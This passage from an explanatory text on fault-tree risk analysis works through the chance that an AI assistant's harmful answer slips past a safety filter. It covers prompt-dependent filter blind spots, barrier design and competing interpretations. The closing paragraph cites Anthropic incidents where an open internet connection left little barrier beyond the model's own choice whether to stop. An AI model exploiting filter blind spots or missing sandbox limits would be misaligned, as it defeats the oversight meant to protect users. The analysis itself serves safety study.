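so the top event has a probability of about 1 percent.

Two failures in 100 give only a rough estimate of p(x), with an exact interval of 0.24 to 7.0 percent. The top event's probability rises with p(x), so the investigator can run both ends of the interval through the tree to get its range, which is 0.12 to 3.5 percent, a thirtyfold difference. The filter's 10 percent is also an estimate. If it came from 20 misses in 200 harmful answers, its interval is 6 to 15 percent, and using the upper ends of both intervals raises the top event's upper figure to 5.2 percent.

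Now suppose that the filter's misses depend on the prompt. On one kind of prompt in ten it misses every harmful answer, and on the rest it catches them all. Before the incident, an analyst who did not know which kind this prompt was would have computed 0.1 × (1 − 0.98⁵), or 0.96 percent, almost the same as before. But the incident has shown which kind it is. A harmful answer got through, which can only happen where the filter is blind. The filter's leaf is therefore 1, and the top event has probability

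$$1-0.98^5 \approx 0.096$$

with a range of 1.2 to 31 percent. Tying the misses to the prompt has made the event about ten times as likely for the next user who sends the same prompt and asks for five answers.

The investigator can check which version is right by running the filter on the two harmful resamples. A filter that misses 10 percent of harmful answers at random would miss both only 1 time in 100. Another 900 resamples should yield about 18 more harmful answers, enough to measure the filter's miss rate on this prompt instead of using one from a test on other prompts.

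For the company's whole traffic, the tree needs a row for each kind of prompt. Suppose the averages are again 2 percent harmful answers and 10 percent filter misses, but the two vary together:

| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Harmful answers | Missed by the filter | Harm within five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 1% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Unusual | 5% | 21% | 86% | 63% |

Weighting the last column by the shares gives 3.4 percent, compared with 1.0 percent from the averages. If 10,000 users a month each asked for five answers, the company should expect about 340 of them to receive at least one harmful answer, not 100.

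The company can also use the tree to compare barriers. Removing the "regenerate" button would cut the risk on the incident's prompt from 9.6 to 2 percent if the filter cannot detect the harmful answers. A second filter with the same blind spot would not reduce the risk. If the company instead rewrites the assistant's instructions, 100 resamples may be too few to judge the change. Even if the failure probability stayed at 2 percent, there would be a 13 percent chance of seeing no harmful answer in 100 resamples. Ruling out a 2 percent rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 150 answers without a failure.

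### What each view makes of this tree

Those who hold that every prompt has its own failure probability would accept 0.02 for the model's leaf, with its interval, and would insist that the filter's leaf be measured on the same prompt. They would put the probability of the incident at 9.6 percent if the filter always misses this failure and about 1 percent if it errs at random. This is the right reading for the incident, because the prompt is known and the assistant draws its answers at random. These probabilities do not measure the risk for users who send other prompts.

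Engineers who attribute the randomness to which inputs arrive would object that the tree lacks a leaf for someone sending this prompt, which the investigator has treated as certain. If one user in 1,000 sends a prompt of this kind, the probability of the top event through this route is about 1 in 10,000 per user, even with the blind filter. The engineers would add the probabilities for other kinds of prompt in the same way. They are right for a forecast, and the 3.4 percent in the table follows their method, except that it uses p(x) instead of a fixed right or wrong answer.

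On the design-fault view, neither 2 percent nor 10 percent belongs in the tree, because the model can produce the harmful answer, the filter cannot detect it, and both defects will remain until someone removes them. With the seed of the logged run, both leaves would be 1, but the next user gets a new seed and still faces a risk of 9.6 percent. The view is much stronger for faults that don't depend on random sampling. In Anthropic's incidents, the open internet connection was present in every run of the affected tasks, so its leaf should be 1. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on the one layer of defence that this fault removed. Without that layer, the AND gate that should have combined several barriers contained little except the model's own choice whether to stop.
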